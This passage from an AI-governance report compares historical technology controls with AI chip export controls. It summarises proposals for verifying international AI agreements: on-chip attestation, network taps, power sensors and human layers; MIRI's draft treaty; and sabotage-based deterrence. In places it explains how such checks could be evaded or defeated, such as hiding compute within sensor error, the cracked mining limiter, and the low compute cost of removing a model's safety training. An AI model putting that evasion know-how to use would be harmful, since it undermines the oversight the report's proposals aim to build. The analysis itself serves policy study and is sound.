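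Computers offer a better measure of delay. IBM announced its System/360 in 1964. Soviet engineers studied a machine smuggled through Poland and spent roughly 1967 to 1972 working out how to copy the design. Their version went into production about eight years after IBM's announcement, when IBM was already selling the next generation. Even a capable state that owns examples of a technology can take years to reproduce it. However, it's unclear how much of the delay CoCom caused, because Soviet factories also had serious problems.

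CoCom is the closest of these precedents to the current export controls on chips. Both cover complicated hardware from a few suppliers, depend on allies with commercial reasons to sell, and target a large state with good engineers. China is much richer than the Soviet Union was and far more involved in world trade, so it has more ways to buy what it lacks or learn to make it.

### Limits built into commercial products

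In February 2021 Nvidia began selling a gaming graphics card designed to detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and run it at about half speed, because miners were buying up its cards. It soon extended the limit to other models. By May 2022 miners had found a way around the limit and could mine at full speed on the affected cards.

The example is uncomfortably close to proposals for AI chips because it involved the same manufacturer, a similar processor and owners who had the hardware in their hands and could make money by defeating the limit. But it was far from a full test. Nvidia was protecting the supply of a product that cost a few hundred dollars, and the card had no sealed case or tamper sensors. The limit also had to recognise one forbidden task among many permitted ones, whereas an expiring licence is simpler because it stops all work on the chip once it lapses.

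Apple's Activation Lock has lasted since 2013. When someone erases a locked iPhone and tries to set it up again, the phone contacts Apple, which refuses to activate it without the previous owner's password. In the year after Apple introduced the lock, iPhone thefts fell by 25% in New York and 40% in San Francisco, according to officials there. Thieves can still sell a locked phone for parts, but it is worth much less to them.

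A licensed AI chip could work like the iPhone's anti-theft lock, staying disabled until a remote server approved it. But iPhone owners want the lock and keep it on, and phone thieves rarely have the laboratory equipment to break it. The buyer of a licensed chip may be the one trying to break the lock, and may be a government with the resources to do so.

### What separated the successes from the failures

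The table compares the precedents on four conditions and gives the outcome of each precedent. The entries are simplified, and the last two rows apply the same conditions to AI.

| Controlled item | Few suppliers | Easy to copy | Checks after sale or declaration | Holders mostly share the aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Few nuclear states, several secret programmes |
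| Biological agents | No | Yes | No | Partly | Large secret Soviet programme |
| Encryption software | No | Yes | No | No | Worldwide spread |
| Clipper chip | Yes | No | No | No | Few buyers |
| CoCom machine tools and computers | Yes | Slowly | Rarely | No | Delay and serious leaks |
| Mining limit | Yes | No | No | No | Defeated |
| Activation Lock | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Still in use |
| AI chips | Yes | Slowly | Just beginning | No | Smuggling, but also a Chinese shortage |
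| Model weights | No, once released | Yes | No | No | Rapid spread |

The clearest difference between these cases is how easily the technology could be copied. Controls on encryption software had little chance of working once a single copy was abroad, and the same is true of released model weights. When each new unit had to come from a factory, controls at least raised the price or caused a delay.

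But scarcity alone wasn't enough. The Clipper chip and the mining limit each came from a single source, and both failed because the people who held the hardware, or were supposed to buy it, wanted something else. Safeguards and Activation Lock work partly because most of the people they affect are content with them. Controls on AI chips have less of this support, because Chinese developers want the chips and the Chinese government wants developers to have them.

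That could change if governments came to fear superintelligence as much as they feared nuclear war. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to stop the spread of nuclear weapons while aiming thousands of warheads at each other. The nonproliferation system was weak at first, and Asterisk notes that strengthening it took about three decades and several shocks, including India's 1974 nuclear test and the discoveries in Iraq. Chip controls may not have that long. Ansari warns that a few companies' dominance of chipmaking may last no longer than it takes to develop the controls.

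Seven precedents can't show which of four conditions matters most, especially since the conditions tend to occur together. These cases are also famous because of how they ended, and another choice of cases might suggest different lessons. Whether a control looks like a success also depends on when someone judges it. In 1975, a year after India's nuclear test, the CIA listed ten more countries that might build the bomb, and anyone who had drawn up this table then would probably have counted the nuclear controls as a failure.

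## Design studies of agreements between states

American law can require Nvidia, but not Huawei, to build a meter or a licence into its chips. By the rough estimate given earlier, China's home-made AI chips are equivalent to about 600,000 H100s, 20 times as many as it takes to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

The Chinese government likewise has no say over what goes into a data centre in Texas, and little reason to believe an American report that nobody there is training a superintelligence. Each government could try to slow the other by withholding machines and materials, or threaten to attack its data centres. Otherwise the two have to agree on limits and find a way to check that both comply.

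### What inspectors would have to establish

Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, most of them at RAND, give the most detailed account of such checks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They assume that each country declares its large groups of AI chips and what it uses them for. Inspectors then have to answer four questions:

- Did the declared work happen as described?
- Did that work follow the rules?
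- Did the declared data centres also do large jobs that nobody declared?
- Are there any undeclared data centres?

A state can cheat through a single gap, so perfect meters in every declared building achieve little if nobody looks for hidden buildings. Baker and colleagues describe six sets of methods, which they call layers, each of which could in principle answer all four questions on its own.

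### The six layers

The on-chip layer relies on security features inside the AI chip. The chip starts only with approved system software, which then signs a certificate showing what code and data produced each model. This gives inspectors the clearest view of the work. Part of the technology exists, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot to test a model confidentially.

It also has the worst security problems. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technology of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in a finished chip's circuits, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. Each side would also distrust chips the other made.

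Network taps, the second layer, are separate devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips. A computer that both sides trust compares the sample with the declared job. Engineers could add taps to chips already in use, and both governments could examine the design. But a tap that caught all the traffic would have to sit inside equipment that manufacturers package with the chips, and the manufacturers would have to redesign that equipment. Inspectors also couldn't read encrypted traffic unless the owner shared the key.

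The third layer uses sensors that measure power, heat or electromagnetic signals. Inspectors rerun randomly chosen parts of the declared training on their own computers. If they get about the same result, the declared job is probably genuine, and the sensors show whether the chips did anything else. For example, if a job should keep a data centre busy for 70 days but the chips ran at full power for 100, the owner has to explain the other 30 days.

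This method can miss a lot of computation in a large data centre. With a measurement error of 5%, the owner of 100,000 H100s could hide the work of 5,000 of them. In 100 days, those 5,000 could do about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, five times what was needed to train DeepSeek's V3.

The remaining three layers rely on people. In a whistleblower programme, employees see some of their employer's declarations and regularly meet inspectors in private, where they can report any that are false. In interviews, inspectors question staff and look for contradictions. National intelligence agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages, and don't need the other country's permission.

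These methods work best against large projects. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. As AI takes over more of the engineering, a secret project will need fewer people, though people will still have to build and maintain the data centre.

### How the layers support one another

A government that wants to defeat the on-chip layer needs engineers to find a flaw and technicians to tamper with the chips. Any of them might disclose this, so whistleblower programmes and interviews also make the technical layers harder to cheat.

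Adding layers helps less if the same trick defeats several of them. Suppose that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each have a 40% chance of exposing a secret project. If their failures were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be:

1 − 0.6^3 ≈ 78%

But a government that limits the project to a few loyal, closely watched people weakens all three at once, so the real figure would be lower.

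The human layers could start first because they need no new hardware. Sensors and taps could come next, once manufacturers had made enough of them. Using one for every chip would require millions of devices, while using one for every rack would be cheaper but less precise. Secure chips would come last, for the reasons given in the engineering section.

Baker and colleagues list many unsolved problems. Nobody can yet prove from a large cluster's recorded traffic that the cluster ran only the declared job. Inspectors also need ways to recognise code and data designed to fool a partial re-run, predict how much power an efficient version of a job should use, and check a finished chip against its published design. Most of these had received little or no research by early 2025. One funder had given $4.1 million for work on FlexHEG, the sealed-case design described earlier.

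They also doubt that any system of checks can keep a given level of ability out of reach forever, because reaching it will take less and less compute. They would use verification to watch the most advanced projects while the rest of society prepares its defences. MIRI, the research group that proposed the limit of 16 H100s mentioned earlier, wants to keep dangerous abilities out of reach for much longer.

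### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the claim that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. An agreement based on that view can't tolerate a single exception. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full draft of one, led by the United States and China and lasting for decades if necessary. It sets these limits on training:

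| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model from before the agreement | Banned |

The ban starts at less than a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek's V3. Covenant-72B, the largest decentralized training run described earlier, would have needed approval. To approve a run, one American and one Chinese inspector would have to be on site and agree in writing, so either country could block a medium-sized project anywhere in the coalition.

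Each country would have 120 days to find every group of chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are. The owner of a smaller group might have to move it into a larger building and use it remotely. Countries would update their lists every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction.

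Scher and colleagues don't trust the controls in today's chips, so their draft agreement would at first put inspectors inside the data centres. If the inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to turn the chips off. Better on-chip controls could later replace some of the inspectors, and the draft allows for chips that the coalition can disable remotely.

The draft also bans some research, including work on better general training methods, decentralised training and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues assume that without this ban, the compute needed for a given ability would fall threefold a year. The limit of 16 H100s would then have to drop to about half an H100 after three years to prevent the same ability. Scher separately estimated a 16-fold yearly fall, which would require a limit of one H100 after one year. The agreement therefore depends as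 much on controlling research as on controlling chips. Scher and colleagues think restricting researchers is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

If someone reports a suspicious site, the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the draft requires the United States and China to agree on each inspection, so either could veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, avoids this problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of the governing council vote to stop it.

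A country accused of cheating has five days to explain. The coalition can then demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members may hack a project to sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They must state publicly what they are attacking and what would make them stop, and other members promise not to retaliate.

A country that wants to leave the agreement has to give a year's notice and, before leaving, hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Neither superpower seems likely to do that. If one refused, the other would have to decide whether to attack the data centres of a country with nuclear weapons.

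### Whether inspectors could find the chips

Scher and colleagues estimate how hard it would be to find data centres of different sizes. The table compares these estimates with the time a data centre of each size would need for a forbidden run, at the 40% utilisation assumed throughout.

| H100s in one place | How hard to find | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 7 hours | 29 days |
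| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | 10 months | 79 years |
| 16 | Challenging | 5 years | 500 years |

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take two years, instead of five, to perform 10^24 FLOP, because they assume faster calculations in a less precise number format. On either estimate, the draft's limit and registration threshold fit each other reasonably well, because a single group of chips small enough to escape registration would take years to exceed the limit.

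The gap is in the middle of the table, where a group of about 290 H100s falls between "unclear" and "quite difficult". Such a group could do a run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, which is less than the 120 days that countries are given to find their chips. A limit of 10^26 would be much easier to enforce, since breaking it within a year would require a building that intelligence agencies could probably find. Scher and colleagues chose the lower limit because nobody knows how much compute is dangerous and because methods will probably improve before governments sign an agreement.

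Nobody seems to have counted the chips held in small groups. At the end of 2025, everyone except the five largest owners held nearly 6 million H100-equivalents. Many are in large buildings owned by companies such as xAI, so the number in small groups must be lower. But if inspectors missed 1% of the 6 million, those chips could do about 200 runs of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. Smuggled chips would be especially hard to find, because many Chinese buyers bought only a few hundred at a time and had good reason not to keep records.

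A cooperative government could do a lot to find missing chips by requiring owners to report what they have, searching sellers' records and questioning the technicians who build data centres. Missing chips matter most in a country whose government wants to hide them.

The checks Baker and colleagues describe wouldn't fully solve this either. They designed their six layers for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s could do about 7 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, seven times MIRI's limit. Baker and colleagues think secure chips and network taps might also work for smaller projects, but those layers need the most engineering.

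### Deterrence by sabotage

Two rival states might restrain each other without signing an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (a technology entrepreneur) argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build a superintelligence. It would start with spying and covert hacking and, if necessary, attack power supplies or the data centres themselves. If both sides expect this, neither gains by racing. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

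Deterrence is attractive because it doesn't depend on a rival's consent or on controls in its chips. It relies instead on the large size of the rival's AI project, since a data centre that needs its own power station is easy to hit.

Critics doubt the nuclear comparison. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but a training run that leads to superintelligence may look like any other until it is finished. A government that waits for proof may therefore act too late, but acting on suspicion risks bombing a data centre that was running a chatbot. The important advance might also be a new method, which satellites cannot detect.

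Sabotage may also only delay a project. Scher and colleagues recount that the United States and Israel reportedly used a computer program called Stuxnet to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, but by June 2025 both countries thought they had to bomb Iran's nuclear sites. Nuclear inspectors then lost access to key sites, so the bombing made it harder to know what was left. An AI developer could recover faster than Iran did if it kept copies of the weights elsewhere and spread its training over several data centres. Unlike China and the United States, Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

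The proposal could make a race less attractive even if the threat of attack didn't work every time. A government that fears an attack based on a misunderstanding also has a reason to show its rival what its data centres are doing. Sensors and signed reports could then help keep the peace even without a treaty. But deterrence works badly if neither side knows what the other would attack. MIRI's draft is clearer because it sets a limit and a procedure to follow before any attack. It bases the right to attack on self-defence under the United Nations Charter, but many international lawyers would not accept a pre-emptive strike on a data centre as self-defence, especially in a country that never signed.

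### Politics in late 2026

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement didn't exist. It still doesn't, but people in the industry now talk openly about slowing down. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, which they said the world lacks (Fortune, 2026).

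The signers want to be able to slow down later but don't specify the tools, which could include chip verification. They are motivated by the same problem that Baker and colleagues address. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might prefer a slower pace but no company can risk slowing down alone. Anthropic said in June that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, according to BizPac Review's *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development* (2026).

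The US government can already stop its own companies without special chips. Fortune reports that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks in 2026. But the government lacks a way to know whether developers in China have stopped as well.

The letter also points to a weakness in MIRI's draft. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi reads it as a sign that many employees expect automated AI research to speed up soon. MIRI's draft lets companies keep running their existing models, because in August 2025 those models didn't seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. If newer models can, inspectors will have to check what models are doing as well as whether anyone is training them, which is much harder.

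Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November (Amodei, 2026). He proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He would also have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These measures regulate companies directly, so they don't need chips that report or block work. They would apply to American developers and leave open how to check Chinese ones.

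The plan's prospects are uncertain. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that it met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. But according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Democrats, whose leaders want AI legislation, will take over both houses of Congress in January.

The White House has preferred voluntary promises. Under an accord signed in September, six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, Reuters reported in December. Nvidia is one of the six, but neither promise involves its chips. Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The independent checks could eventually cover hardware,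 but that would require much more than a statement of principles.

None of these four initiatives commits anyone to hardware verification. The Chip Security Act comes closer, but it would only help officials find exported chips.

### Who stays outside

Under MIRI's draft agreement, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines to make them, to countries that hadn't signed, and would need permission to sell those countries other advanced chips. A country that joined could buy chips and use them under supervision. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a similar bargain, with technical support for members and export controls against everyone else. Chips in his design would report their use to an international agency, which could lower the limit on computing as methods improved.

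These incentives are strong for a country that needs new chips but weaker for one that already has enough. According to the Federal Reserve analysis cited earlier, the United States and China have about 88% of the world's high-end AI compute. If the remaining 12% share held at the end of 2025, other countries had about 2.4 million H100-equivalents, more than 80 times what the 10^26 run needs. Most of those countries would probably sign if the United States and China both insisted. But if even one country with a few large data centres refused, the coalition would have to choose between tolerating those data centres and attacking them.

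Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but China doesn't recognise its government. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing an agreement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

Deterrence leaves out even more countries, because those that can't sabotage an American or Chinese project have no influence over it, although they would share the danger. Deterrence also does little against terrorists, who have no large data centre to threaten. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore combine it with controls that keep chips and model weights away from such groups.

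Moving chips into declared buildings would make it harder for criminals to train a model, because fewer chips would change hands without a record and thieves would have to steal them from a guarded site. Private companies would also struggle to start a secret project, because they would have to buy chips in small lots and keep them in separate places.

The draft agreement would do much less to stop criminals from running an existing model. The largest open-weight models fit on 13 H100s, so anyone could own enough chips to run one without registering them. With a faster number format, 16 H100s could reach the draft's limit on further training in about 73 days, and removing a model's safety training takes far less computing than the limit allows.

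Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already public. The agreement they propose would limit criminals to roughly the models available when it took effect, so criminals could still use any capable open-weight model released before then.
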